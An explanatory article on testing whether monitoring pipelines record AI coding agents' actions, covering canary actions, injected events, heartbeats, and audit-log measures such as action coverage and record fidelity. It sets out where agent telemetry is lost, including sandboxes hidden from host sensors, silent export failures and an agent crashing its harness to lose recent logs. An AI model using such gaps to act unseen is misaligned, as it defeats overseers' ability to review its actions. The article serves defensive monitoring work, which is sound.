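# Measuring telemetry coverage with canary actions and injected test events

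## Telemetry and how an action becomes a stored record

Telemetry is the set of records that a monitoring system collects about actions on the systems it watches. When someone logs in, a program starts or a file appears, software writes a short structured entry about it, and other software carries that entry to a searchable store. Security teams use these entries to find intruders, and companies that run AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions through software tools) use them to find out what the agents did. Telemetry coverage is the share of a stated set, such as machines or types of action, that the system records. Testers can measure it by performing a known, harmless action on a watched machine, called a canary action, and then looking for its record. They can also feed in a fabricated record, called an injected event, and look for that.

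*The Validated Canary*, Ostrich's account of how the security company Red Canary checks its own systems, gives the example of someone typing `whoami`, a command that prints the current user's name. The resulting record has seven fields, including the event type (a process start), the command line, the program's location on disk, a hash that identifies the program file, and the time. The record doesn't mark the event as good or bad, and that judgement comes later, if at all.

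### One file write, from sensor to search

Suppose a company runs AI coding agents on its own Linux servers. An agent can write files, run shell commands, make web requests and message other agents. Each of these is a channel, a route by which the agent can affect or communicate with something outside itself. The agent works in a sandbox, a walled-off environment on the server. A program called the harness runs the agent, executes its tool calls and usually logs them. If the agent writes a file, `/work/new plan.txt`, the record of that write has to pass through seven stages without being lost for someone to find it a week later.

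A sensor observes the action and writes the first record. The harness can serve as the sensor, as it does in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, when a tool such as Write finishes, Claude Code logs the tool's name, an ID for the call, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and the sizes of the input and the result. It logs the tool's arguments, which include the file name, only if the operator turns on a separate setting.

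A program writes a file by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, and a sensor in the kernel can observe that call regardless of what the harness logs. A sandbox can hide the call from that sensor, however. The open-source sandbox gVisor handles its programs' system calls in a substitute kernel and passes none of them through to the host, according to its documentation. The substitute kernel makes some host calls for its own purposes, but these do not match the program's calls one to one, so a sensor on the host can miss the agent's write. InfoQ (2022) reported that Falco, an open-source sensor, could not monitor system calls inside gVisor sandboxes before version 0.32.1. Engineers at Google and Sysdig fixed this by giving Falco the stream of calls that gVisor itself collects. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes how the sandbox streams its programs'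 actions to a separate process outside it. An operator who moves agents into gVisor without changing an old host sensor will lose the record at the first step.

If the sandbox is instead an ordinary container, which shares the host's kernel, and the sensor is Linux Audit, the kernel's own recording system, the next stage is the filter. According to *Towards Efficient Auditing for Real-Time Systems* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022), the system call reaches an audit hook, and the kernel compares it with rules that an administrator wrote in advance and produces a record only if one matches. The audit system loads these rules at startup from a file described in the manual page *audit.rules(7)*. If the rules name `/home` but not `/work`, the agent's write to `/work` produces no record.

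Commercial products also filter events, by rules the customer may never see. Nixu's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a post by a security company's incident investigators about Microsoft's monitoring product, describes a machine on which another security tool had recorded new files in the Windows temp folder but Defender had not. When the investigators repeated the action in a lab, Defender recorded only file deletions in that folder, although it did record writes to the temp folder under the user's profile. They found no documentation of this difference. The gap mattered in one incident, where an intruder had probably used the Windows temp folder to collect data for theft.

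A record that passes the filter waits in a queue in the kernel's memory until a background program writes it to disk. The kernel does not wait for that program. If system calls arrive faster than the program can empty the queue, Bansal and colleagues note, the queue overflows and records are lost. Linux counts the lost records but does not keep their contents. An operator can display the count with the control program documented in *auditctl(8)*. Harnesses also buffer their logs. Claude Code sends its log entries every five seconds by default, and according to Anthropic, any entries still waiting are lost if something kills the process first. An agent that crashes its own harness can therefore cause the last few seconds of its log to be lost.

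The forwarder carries records off the machine. A common one is the OpenTelemetry Collector, part of an open-source toolkit for handling telemetry. According to OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency*, when the destination is unreachable, the Collector holds records in a queue (often 1,000 batches by default) and retries for up to five minutes, then drops the oldest. It also drops new arrivals once the queue is full, and a crash erases any queue held only in memory. With the default settings, a ten-minute network fault can therefore lose the record of the agent's file write.

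Forwarding can fail on a far larger scale. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that on 2 September 2024, a fix to Microsoft's log collection service triggered a bug in an internal monitoring agent (a small data-collecting program, not an AI agent), and some of these agents failed to upload their data. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, which was to restart the agents or their servers periodically. Several weeks of customers' logs were incomplete, including sign-in records, and some of the data could not be recovered.

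At the receiving end, a parser splits each record into fields and gives them the names used in the store. A search can still miss a record that has been stored. In the forum thread *Auditd module + file access = some paths are hex-encoded*, a user tracking all access to a shared volume found that some file paths had arrived as hexadecimal strings. For example, `/work/new plan.txt` becomes `2F776F726B2F6E657720706C616E2E747874`, which a search for the plain name will not match.

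The index is the structure that makes stored records searchable, and it can reject records. In Elasticsearch, a widely used store, each field has a type, and a record with text in a field meant for whole numbers is rejected. By default, the store returns an error to the program that sent the record. If that program ignores the error, the record is lost. Elastic's *Failure store* describes a separate set of indices that an operator can turn on to keep rejected records. The sender then receives a success message with a small flag, and ordinary searches still don't cover the rejected records.

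The last stage is the search, which can fail through human error even when the software works. In *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, Mitropoulos recalls a fellow analyst who spent hours looking for file hashes in the logs of a web proxy, a server that relays web traffic. The logs were being collected and the search tool worked, but those logs had never contained file hashes, so the search could not have found any.

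### Why a running sensor is weak evidence

A search returns the same empty result whichever stage failed, and also if the agent never wrote the file. Gaps in telemetry are hard to notice because the missing record would have been the sign that something had happened.

The usual checks cover only part of the route from action to stored record. A configuration file records what someone intended the sensor and filter to do, and a running sensor process shows that one program on one machine has not crashed. Neither is evidence that the forwarder, parser or index is working. Mitropoulos describes a client in Germany that complained that its monitoring team had failed to detect certain activity. The team was responsible for the affected systems, but the client had never forwarded their logs, and neither side knew this. Better detection rules would not have helped, because the team had no logs from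 those systems to run them on.

The same pattern turns up with a single machine. Nagar (2025), writing on Microsoft's support forum, described a computer for which the Defender portal held no events, even though every indicator an administrator would normally check looked healthy: the computer appeared in the inventory, its sensor service was running, and real-time protection was enabled. This is one user's report, and the diagnosis of a fault in Microsoft's data intake is the user's own. Red Canary's testers found a milder version in their own system, where partner companies' sensors had collected some telemetry that never reached Red Canary's engine.

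Agent harnesses can also lose telemetry silently. Claude Code exports no telemetry to the operator's store until the operator turns it on and chooses a destination. Even then, according to Anthropic's guide, export errors are silent by default. If the destination is unreachable or rejects the data, the agent keeps working and the telemetry is discarded without raising an error in the operator's application. The log can therefore be empty even when the configuration looks correct and the agent is busy. To check a logs-only setup, Anthropic recommends submitting a prompt and then looking in the store for the event it should produce. This is a very small coverage test. It exercises every stage at once, which inspecting the settings cannot do, but it covers only one kind of event.

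### Recorded, flagged, reviewed

When people say that a monitoring system "caught" something, they may mean that it recorded the action, that a rule or an automated monitor flagged it, or that a person reviewed it. An action can reach one of these stages without reaching the next. According to Ostrich, Red Canary's detection engine compares incoming records with a library of patterns and raises what the company calls a tipoff when one matches. A suppressor then removes tipoffs that resemble earlier false alarms. A human engineer examines most of the rest, while software handles certain known threats on its own. The agent's file write could stay in the store for a year without matching any pattern, which is the right outcome for nearly all file writes. It could also match a pattern and have its tipoff suppressed before anyone read it.

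If an alert fires on a real action, the record must have reached the rule, so the alert is good evidence that the action was recorded. A missing alert is harder to interpret, because the record may be missing or may be in the store with no rule that applies to it. It therefore helps to score detection and visibility separately, as does DeTT&CT, an open-source tool that Mitropoulos recommends. It rates detection (the quality of the rules) from −1 to 5 and visibility (the telemetry that actually arrives) from 0 to 4. A company that receives telemetry from 50 of its 2,000 machines should give itself a poor visibility score, however good its rules are.

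Coverage tests mainly check whether actions are recorded. It makes sense to settle this first, because nobody can review a record that was never stored. If the records exist, a team can write a missing rule later and run it over them, and a reviewer can return to an alert that everyone ignored.

Most of the methods come from detection engineering, which is the work of writing, testing and maintaining the rules that pick out suspicious activity in telemetry. SANS Institute's *Rethinking Detection Engineering* (2026) argues that this is a continuing engineering discipline rather than one-off rule-writing, partly because rules decay after deployment. Detection engineers borrow many of their tests from adversary emulation, in which a team imitates real attackers on its own systems to see how the defences respond. Red Canary uses Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small scripted tests, as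 one source.

Both fields choose behaviours to imitate from ATT&CK, which its publisher, the American non-profit MITRE (2026), describes as a "globally accessible knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques". A tactic is an attacker's objective, such as persistence, which means keeping access to a machine. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as making a program start whenever the machine does. Many techniques have sub-techniques, such as using particular Windows registry entries to start the program. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the version released on 13 October 2026, which adds some techniques that involve AI.

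ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers do, however, and most of what a coding agent does is ordinary work, so the company with the coding agents would have to draw up its own list, starting from the four channels. Suppose its engineers have an agent write a test file ten times and fetch a test web page ten times, and all twenty records turn up in the search. The engineers would still have to work out how reliably file writes and web requests leave a record. They would also have to work out what, if anything, the results imply about two things they didn't test: messages between agents, and files written by a script that the agent launched from the shell.

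## Canary actions, injected events and heartbeats

The company's engineers performed canary actions when they had an agent write ten test files and fetch a test page ten times. A canary action really happens, so its record starts at the sensor, like the record of any ordinary action.

An injected event is a record of an action that never happened, inserted somewhere in the pipeline (the stages between the sensor and the searchable store). For example, a tester could send the store a record of an agent writing `/work/new plan.txt` when no agent did. The record tests only the stages after the point where it enters.

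A heartbeat is a record that a program sends at fixed intervals so that a missing record reveals a failure. The sender is often the sensor software or the forwarder.

The table shows which of the seven stages each kind of test exercises. Injected events have two columns because testers inject them at different points. The entries apply when the tester looks for the result in the store and heartbeats travel with ordinary records.

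| Stage | Canary action | Event injected at the forwarder | Event injected after parsing | Heartbeat from the sensor software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Yes | No | No | Only that the program is running |
| Filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Queue | Yes | No | No | Depends on the sensor |
| Forwarder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parser | Yes | For the test record's format | No | For the heartbeat's format |
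| Index | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the sensor fails, every injected-event test still passes because the test records don't come from the sensor. A canary action reveals the failure because the test file is on the disk but the store has no record of it. Injected events also miss faults in later stages if they enter the pipeline after the fault. During the Microsoft failure that Help Net Security reported, an event injected downstream of the faulty upload programs would have arrived normally.

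Heartbeats can also pass while a sensor is recording nothing. Duke University's *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)* describes a safe mode in Falcon, a commercial sensor. If a Linux machine runs a kernel that Falcon doesn't support, the sensor stops processing events but keeps sending heartbeats. New kernels often come out before Falcon supports them, so a routine update can put a machine in this state. On a Mac where Falcon lacks full disk access, only its file-system functions are reduced, so a canary action that starts a program might pass while one that writes a file fails.

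A heartbeat is still an easy way to learn that a program is running and can reach the receiver. rsyslog's *immark* describes a module that inserts a "mark" message into the input of rsyslog, a common Linux logging program. An administrator can send the message through the operating system's standard logging call, which other programs use, or directly into rsyslog's internal pipeline, bypassing that call. The default interval is 1,200 seconds, according to rsyslog's *interval*, so a failure just after one mark could go unnoticed for 20 minutes.

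A separate system also has to check for the heartbeat stopping, because the system that sends it might have failed. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* describes a constantly firing alert in a widely used monitoring toolkit. An outside service receives the alert and notifies an engineer if it stops. This tests whether alerts reach people, and it would still pass if every sensor in the company had failed.

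The word "canary" has other uses in computing, all of which come from the birds that miners carried to warn them of carbon monoxide. A honeytoken, which some vendors call a canary token, is a trap, such as a fake password left in a file where only an intruder would find it. It normally produces no signal, whereas a missing signal after a canary action means a fault, because the tester knows that the action happened. In a canary release, a company gives a new version of its software to a few users first and watches for problems before giving it to everyone.

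### A canary test from start to finish

Testers rarely need to invent their own actions. Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* matches each of its tests to an ATT&CK technique, and its main purpose is to find out whether a company's monitoring generates useful telemetry. One of the simplest tests covers hidden files. On Linux and macOS, a file whose name starts with a full stop doesn't appear in ordinary listings, and attackers use this to conceal their tools. The first test in *T1564.001*, the library's page for the technique, consists of two commands:

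```
mkdir /var/tmp/.hidden-directory
echo "T1564.001" > /var/tmp/.hidden-directory/.hidden-file
```

Before running the tests, the tester should write down which events the record should contain. Otherwise, they may accept whatever turned up as a pass. Secureworks' *Atomic Harness* (2023), an open-source tool that runs Atomic Red Team tests and checks the telemetry, reads the expected events from a separate collection of criteria files. (It is a test runner, unrelated to the harness that runs an AI agent.) For the hidden-file test, the criteria list one process event and two file events. These are probably the start of the `mkdir` program, the creation of the directory and the creation of the file, since `echo` is built into the shell and doesn't start a separate program.

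Writing expected results takes more work than writing tests. In November 2023, Secureworks had criteria for the expected results of 51.5% of 443 Linux tests, 17.3% of 202 macOS tests and 12.9% of 1,167 Windows tests. Anyone could still run the other Windows tests, but the tool had no stated expectation to compare their results with.

The tester also needs to tell this run's record from any other. The hidden-file test writes to the same path every time, so today's record looks much like yesterday's. To separate them, Secureworks' tool identifies the shell process that ran the test and collects events from the test's time window. Putting a unique identifier in the action itself is more direct. Haag and Graeber's *Testing adversary technique variations with AtomicTestHarnesses* presents Windows tests that generate a new identifier for each run. In its example, the test starts a program with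 the identifier in its command line, so a sensor that records command lines will also record the identifier.

The marker has to go in a field that the sensor keeps. If engineers put it in a file name, Claude Code's default log will leave it out, and a search for the marker will find nothing.

After running the commands, the tester checks that the action happened, because a missing record is little evidence of a coverage gap if the file was never written. Haag and Graeber's tests use harmless payloads that report back when they have run, and the output includes a field showing whether the technique succeeded. For the hidden file, listing the directory with `ls -a` is enough. Security software can itself cause an action to fail, since many sensors also block activity they classify as dangerous.

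The tester then waits for the sensor to send its data. Secureworks' tool allows several seconds, which would be too short for some pipelines. If the forwarder is still retrying a failed delivery, a tester who stops waiting after ten seconds will count a late record as lost.

Secureworks' tool queries the store through a small adapter that fetches the telemetry and translates it into a common format. Each monitoring product needs its own adapter. The choice of adapter determines how much of the pipeline the test covers. The example that Secureworks supplies reads the results of osquery, an open-source sensor, directly on the test machine. A pass with that adapter is evidence about the sensor but not about the forwarder, the parser or the central store. The "yes" entries in the table's canary column hold only if the tester looks for the record where an investigator would.

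The tool then compares what it found with the criteria and gives each test a status. In Secureworks's published sample results, the hidden-file test was "Validated" because all three expected events were there. A test that copied a user's encryption keys was marked "NoTelemetry". Another, which changed the privileges attached to a program, was "Partial", which leaves open how much of a record is enough. A password-stealing test was "Skipped", so it shouldn't count as a pass or a failure. When events seem to be missing, Secureworks advises looking through everything recorded in the time window, because the matching may have missed them.

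The last step is to clean up, here by deleting the hidden directory. If the directory still exists at the next run, `mkdir` will fail. The test would then probably produce one file event too few, and testers could wrongly blame the sensor.

A "Validated" result shows that records of these two commands reached the location the adapter checked, on one machine and on one occasion. It doesn't show that the sensor would record a hidden file created by another program, or that the same sensor works on another machine.

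### Running canary tests on a schedule

Red Canary automated this cycle with a system called Coalmine, which George Allen describes in a later post in the series Ostrich began. On a schedule, Coalmine creates virtual machines for chosen combinations of operating system and commercial sensor, installs the sensors, runs the tests and then destroys the machines. Destroying the machines takes care of most of the cleanup, though Allen's team still keeps a list of tests it never repeats automatically, including one that deletes the file system. The team sets the sensors to observe without blocking so the test actions can finish.

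One daily set of tests quickly checks that a short list of actions still produces the expected detections. Another uses an internal tool called Vuvuzela to check individual records. Vuvuzela starts a process, gets its name, ID, parent and arguments from the operating system, and saves them as the expected values. Red Canary can then compare these with the stored record field by field. When one of its suppliers released a new data feed, the team also used Coalmine to run the same tests through the old and new feeds, and compared the results before moving customers to the new one.

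When a canary test fails, the tester knows that something is broken between the action and the search. Ostrich explains that Red Canary narrows this down by keeping a copy of its data after each processing step. Testers can then check whether the original record arrived, whether the software translated it into the standard format, and whether the expected tipoff appeared. If a record is present in the original format but missing from the translated data, the parser is the likely cause.

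These checks have found faults in the tests as well as in the monitoring. In one case, the artificial test setup caused a sensor to behave unexpectedly. Unlike a customer's laptop, Coalmine's machines are new, short-lived and set not to block. Its results are therefore good evidence about a sensor product and Red Canary's shared pipeline, but weak evidence about whether the sensor on any particular laptop is working.

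### What injected events are good for

Injected events exercise fewer stages than canary actions, but they have practical advantages. A tester can inject a record of an attack that would be too dangerous to perform, and can inject thousands of records an hour without touching the monitored machines. Injected events also help to locate faults. If a canary action fails but an event injected at the forwarder passes, the problem is probably in the sensor, the filter or the queue.

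Despite its name, Loki Canary is an injected-event test for Loki, a log store made by Grafana Labs. According to Grafana Labs' *Audit data propagation latency and correctness using Loki Canary*, the program writes a line to a log file once a second by default. Each line contains the current time, to the nanosecond, and is padded with the letter "p" to a chosen size. The timestamp serves as the unique marker, and Loki Canary keeps a list of the timestamps it has written. A separate forwarder reads the file and sends the lines to Loki.

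Loki Canary keeps a connection open to Loki and reads its own log lines as they come back. When the next expected line arrives, the program removes its timestamp from the list and records how long the line took to return. If a line arrives before an earlier one, the program counts it as out of order. A line whose timestamp is no longer on the list counts as a duplicate if the program has already received it, and as "unexpected" if it hasn't. Many unexpected lines can mean that lines are arriving after the program has stopped waiting for them.

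By default, the program waits 60 seconds for each line to arrive over the live connection. If the line doesn't arrive, the program queries Loki directly, because the line may still be in the store. The program counts the line as missing only if the query also fails to find it.

A store can also accept a record and lose it later, for example when moving it from memory to long-term storage. To catch this, Loki Canary selects one line every 15 minutes and checks every minute for the next four hours that Loki still has it, which means checking 16 lines at a time. It also compares the number of lines Loki holds for the past 24 hours with the number it should hold. Grafana Labs expects the two to differ by no more than three or four.

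Loki Canary can produce false alarms. At 100 lines a second, it writes 6,000 lines a minute, but a direct query returns at most 1,000. If the live connection drops for a minute, Loki Canary could therefore report thousands of lines as missing when Loki has them all.

A clean result from Loki Canary is strong evidence that its lines are getting from a log file to the store promptly and staying there for at least a few hours. With the `-push` option, the program sends its lines straight to Loki, so the test doesn't cover the forwarder. Neither mode tests a sensor. The lines are also short and uniform, so they wouldn't reveal a parser that fails on long records or on file names with spaces.

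Some injected events test detection rules. *Synthetics* (Hutelmyer, 2022) describes a method from the American retailer Target. For each rule, an engineer writes a fake log entry that should match it. If the rule detects visits to a certain web address, the entry describes a visit that never happened. The system sends the entry to the log collector at regular intervals, and the test passes if the expected alert appears within a time limit. A tag on the entry can keep the alert away from analysts, but then the test doesn't check whether alerts reach them.

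A pass shows that the collector accepted the entry and that the rule still works on entries of that kind. Hutelmyer also hopes that the method will reveal changes in log formats, such as a renamed field that no longer matches the rule. If the collector starts renaming the field, it also renames it in the fake entry, and the test fails, as it should. But if a sensor update renames the field, the fake entry keeps the old name, so the test still passes while the rule misses every real event.

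Google offers a newer version of the idea in SecOps, its security monitoring product. Google's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* explains how an AI system reads a report about an attack, picks out the behaviours worth detecting and writes events to represent them. One sample event records the user `victim_user` starting the PowerShell script `dump.ps1`. SecOps takes in the events, runs detection rules over them and reports which behaviours no rule matched. The AI can then draft rules for those behaviours.

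Google describes this as "full-funnel" testing, but the simulated events are already in Google's standard format when they enter. According to the same page, the check on raw log parsing happens separately, while the AI is generating the events. If a company's parser puts PowerShell command lines in the wrong field, the test can still pass, because the simulated event has the command line in the right field and the rule matches it. A pass therefore shows that a rule would match a well-formed record of the attack, but not that a real attack would produce such a record. The evaluation can also cover archived rules, so the tester should check that the company runs the rule that matched.

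SecOps uses a label to separate simulated events from real ones. Ordinary searches hide labelled events, and alerts based on them don't open cases or start automatic responses. This protects analysts from false alarms, but a tester who forgets to turn on the display of simulated data won't find the events and may conclude that they were lost. Testers who send events directly through Google's API must add the label themselves, or SecOps will have no label to distinguish the simulated attack from a real one.

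In all of these tests, acceptance by the receiving system is weak evidence that an event was recorded correctly, because the record can still disappear or change afterwards. *Powering An Ecosystem Of Pedagogical AI Agents* (2026) describes more careful tests of a data system for AI teaching tools. The testers checked that the system accepted valid events and refused invalid ones. They also compared the data they had sent with the records in the database, and checked that the row counts matched. These tests cover the route from the receiving interface to storage well, but they don't show whether the teaching tools send an event for everything they do.

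### Replayed incidents and canaries run by the harness

Some tests are harder to classify, such as when a company keeps the logs from a real break-in and later feeds them back into its monitoring system. For the system under test, a replayed log is an injected event, because nobody performs the action during the test and today's sensor has nothing to observe. It may look like a canary action because the original action was real and a sensor recorded it.

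Splunk, which makes a widely used log store, publishes recordings for this purpose. Its *Linux Auditd Hidden File* offers a Linux Audit log of the hidden-file technique, made in a lab on 14 August 2024. Splunk's *Atomic Red Team* gives a one-line command for sending another recording into a chosen index. Replaying the hidden-file log would test whether the parser and the rules can handle an authentic record, which is better than testing them on an invented one. However, the test would pass just as easily if no machine on the network had Linux Audit turned on.

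Old recordings have other weaknesses. They preserve the format that the sensor used at the time, and their timestamps may fall outside the period that a rule examines, so Google's procedure shifts the timestamps forward. A library of replayed incidents also contains only actions that some sensor recorded, so it omits anything an intruder did that left no record. Repeating the intruder's commands on a test machine, which would be a canary action, could expose such a gap.

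In an AI agent, the model normally proposes a tool call, and the harness checks whether the agent has permission, carries out the call and logs it. Engineers could leave out the model and write a script that gives the harness a ready-made call to write a test file. This would be convenient because the script costs almost nothing to run and does the same thing every time. The file write is real, so it is a proper canary action for a kernel sensor, provided that it happens in the same sandbox as the agent's own work. If the script ran directly on the host, the test could pass even though the host's sensor can't detect activity inside the sandbox.

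In the harness's own log, whether the scripted test is a canary action or an injected event depends on which entry the engineers want to test. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed design for agent logs, keeps separate fields for the action that the model proposed and the command that actually ran. The scripted test exercises the second field properly, because a command really runs. The first field would hold a proposal that no model made, so for that field the test is an injected event. Anthropic says that Claude Code, when an operator turns on detailed tracing, similarly records the request to the model, the wait for permission and the execution of the tool as separate entries. A script that starts at the execution step doesn't test the first two.

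To test the whole sequence, the engineers have to ask the agent to write the file and let the model make the call, which gives them less control over the action. The model might refuse, change the file name or use a shell command instead of the Write tool. If it used a shell command, the file would exist and the log would contain that command but no Write entry, which a simple comparison would score as a failure. The engineers should therefore check whether the file is on disk and which tool the agent used before they decide that a record is missing.

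## What counts as a recorded action

Suppose the engineers have confirmed that the test file is on disk and found an entry for it in the store. Whether this is a pass depends on what they need the entry for. A tester who checks only that an entry exists will miss three kinds of problem. The entry might leave out the file's name (a lack of fidelity), name the file but not the agent that wrote it (a failure of linkage), or be complete but arrive two hours too late for anyone to act on it.

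### Existence and fidelity

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The log shows that the agent made a call, but not the query or the data returned. The entry would look the same whether the agent read one customer's address or copied the whole customer table.

They use two measures to separate these problems. Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the log. Relevant actions are the ones somebody may later need to check, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and tasks handed to another agent. Whoever runs the system has to decide which actions belong in this set, $S$. For an action $s$, let $\hat F(s)$ be all the fields about it that the log contains, pooled across entries. Then

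$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac{|\{s\in S:\hat F(s)\neq\emptyset\}|}{|S|}$$

One surviving field is enough for an action to count. Record Fidelity (RF) is the average share of required fields that survive, taken over the actions that left a trace. Let $C$ be the set of those actions, and let $F(s)$ be the smallest set of fields from which an investigator could reconstruct what $s$ did. Then

$$\mathrm{RF}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s\in C}\frac{|F(s)\cap\hat F(s)|}{|F(s)|}$$

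The earlier example had twenty canary actions, ten file writes and ten web requests. The engineers decide that a usable record needs four fields: the tool, the target (a file path or web address), the size of the input, and whether the call succeeded. With Claude Code's default settings, all twenty entries arrive, but none contains the target. ACR is 20/20, or 1, and RF is 3/4, or 0.75. Nobody could tell from any of the entries which file the agent wrote or which page it fetched, even though both scores are fairly high.

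RF gives every field the same weight, so a log without targets scores the same as a log without sizes. RF is also an average, so a score of 0.75 could come from twenty entries that each lack a quarter of the required fields, or from fifteen complete entries and five that contain none of them. The second log would be much more useful. Reporting the number of complete records as well, which is 0 for the first log and 15 for the second, helps distinguish them.

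Neither measure is safe to report alone. If five of the twenty entries disappear, ACR falls to 0.75, but RF stays the same, or rises if those five were the worst entries, because RF excludes actions that left no trace. Both measures also equal 1 by convention when there were no relevant actions, so an idle agent gets perfect scores. Canary actions avoid this problem because the testers know that at least twenty actions took place.

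### Which fields are required

The required fields depend on the questions people will use the log to answer. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as "this tool needs the user's approval first". Checking a rule against a log can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or fail to decide because the log is insufficient. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains.

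For example, the company might require its agents to get approval before writing outside `/work`. If the harness logs the path and time of every write but never logs approvals, an investigator can see that an agent wrote to `/etc` but can't tell whether anyone approved it. More entries of the same kind wouldn't help, and later analysis can't show whether the write was approved unless some trace of the approval survived elsewhere.

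The proof is short because a decidable rule is defined as one whose required fields all appear somewhere among the relevant entries. Nian and colleagues say it is not a deep result, but it is useful in practice. Engineers can list the fields each rule needs and check the record of a single canary action for them. They should still check each kind of action separately. If the harness logs the approval for only one write in ten, nobody can check whether the other nine were approved, but the proof doesn't apply because the field is not missing everywhere.

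For known attacks, security teams may be able to build on work at MITRE to identify the minimum telemetry needed to detect a technique, which Cunningham and Feffer (2026) describe in *Context to Confidence*. A related guide, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring*, grades the fidelity of a whole log source. A source gets 1 if its entries show little more than that an event occurred, and 4 if they are very detailed and contain unique identifiers that lead to related events. The grade is a judgement about what a source can provide, whereas RF measures what arrived. Even if a source is graded 4, a faulty parser could still remove the command line from one of its records.

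### Linkage and timeliness

Nian and colleagues also describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. Their measure of linkage, Attribution Completeness, is the share of relevant actions for which the log contains the whole chain, from the component that acted back to whoever made the original request. An action counts as zero if even one link in its chain is missing.

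A log can have high fidelity and still fail on linkage. Aegis, a layer built by some of the same researchers to check and log agents' tool calls, records each call's full arguments and output, but it identifies only the session and the component that made the call, not the earlier links in the chain.

On the company's servers, a shared account could cause the same problem. If ten agents run as one Linux user, a kernel sensor's record of a file write will include that user and a process number. An investigator needs another record to connect the process to the agent. The engineers can test whether this works by having two agents write differently marked files at the same moment, then checking that each marker can be traced to the agent that wrote it. A test with one agent would be too easy, because there would be no other agent to confuse it with.

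To measure timeliness, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends triggering a test event and comparing its timestamp with the time it arrives in the store. The Center's scores run from 1, for data that takes days, to 5, for data that arrives almost instantly. The sensor's and the store's clocks have to agree, because if the sensor's clock is two minutes fast, a three-minute delay will look like one minute.

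A record can arrive promptly but be useless until another record arrives. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the time from a violation to when the log first contains enough to establish it, which they call Audit Detection Latency. If the company's file-write records arrive in five seconds but its approval records arrive in hourly batches, it could take an hour to establish that a write had no approval. This latency is undefined for undetected violations, so its average can be low even when half of all violations go undetected. Average arrival times have a similar flaw, since a lost record has no arrival time.

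### A controlled test of three recorders

*ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment on what three provenance recorders capture. These recorders turn low-level operating system events into a graph of processes, files and the links between them. SPADE got its events from Linux Audit, OPUS intercepted calls to the standard C library, and CamFlow used security hooks inside the kernel.

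A single system call is hard to find in such a graph because just starting and ending a program produces many records. ProvMark, their testing tool, therefore compiles each test program twice, with and without the call. For `close`, which a program uses when it has finished with a file, one version opens and closes a file, and the other only opens it. ProvMark runs both versions several times and discards values that change from run to run, such as timestamps. It then finds the shorter program's graph inside the longer program's graph and subtracts it. Whatever remains is the recorder's trace of `close`. If nothing remains, the result is "empty".

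Chan and colleagues tested 22 common families of system call, or 44 calls counting variants separately, out of more than 300 that Unix-like systems support. An "ok" result means the recorder's own developers judged the remaining graph correct.

| Recorder | "ok" | "Empty" | Empty results that ProvMark's own limits explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| OPUS | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| CamFlow | 32 | 12 | 3 |

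The three recorders have similar totals but miss different calls, and only 20 of the 44 calls were "ok" for all three. SPADE didn't record changes to a file's owner, and CamFlow didn't record the creation of symbolic links. By default, OPUS recorded a program opening or creating a file but not reading from it or writing to it. If the company used OPUS, the agent's file write would leave a record that the file was opened, but not that data was written to it.

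None of the recorders captured `mknodat`, which can create special files such as named pipes. OPUS did capture `mknod`, which does almost the same thing but takes the file's location in a slightly different form.

The calls `exit` and `kill` also gave empty results for all three recorders, but because of how the tests worked. Every program exits when it finishes, whether or not its code calls `exit`, so both versions of the `exit` test contained an exit and the subtraction removed it. The `kill` test ended a process abnormally, which broke the method's assumption that both versions end normally. CamFlow's empty result for `close` was also misleading, because CamFlow does record the kernel freeing a closed file's data structures, but ProvMark couldn't observe this reliably.

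SPADE's result for `setresgid`, which sets a process's group identity, is harder to classify. The test set the group to the value it already had. By default, SPADE watches for changes in group identity rather than for the call itself, so it recorded nothing. The equivalent test for user identity made a change, and SPADE recorded it. The missing `setresgid` record is a gap only for someone who wants to know about every call.

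Results marked "ok" can also differ in how much detail they contain and whether they link related processes. For a renamed file, SPADE's result contained the old and new names, while CamFlow's contained only the new one. For `vfork`, which starts a child process, SPADE recorded the child with no link to its parent. Linux Audit reports a call when it finishes, and the parent's `vfork` didn't finish until the child had exited, so SPADE received the child's actions before the record of its creation. The table marks this result "ok", although an investigator following links from the parent would not reach the child.

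These tests used calls that succeeded. Chan and colleagues also considered an unprivileged user who tries to overwrite `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, by renaming another file. OPUS recorded the failed attempt with its error code. CamFlow recorded nothing, and neither did SPADE, because its default rules covered only successful calls. A company that also wants to know what its agents tried and failed to do needs separate canary actions that are supposed to fail.

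ProvMark discards runs that don't match any other run, so an "ok" shows that a recorder can capture a call, but not how often it does, especially under load. The results are from 2019 and apply to SPADEv2 (the version tagged tc-e3), OPUS 0.1.0.26 and CamFlow 0.4.5, with close to default settings. SPADE's developers fixed two bugs found during the work, but both appeared only with non-default settings, so the fixes are no evidence that later versions capture more of the 44 calls. Anyone relying on a current version should rerun the tests. The full set took Chan and colleagues a few hours.

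### Telemetry and alerts in ATT&CK Evaluations

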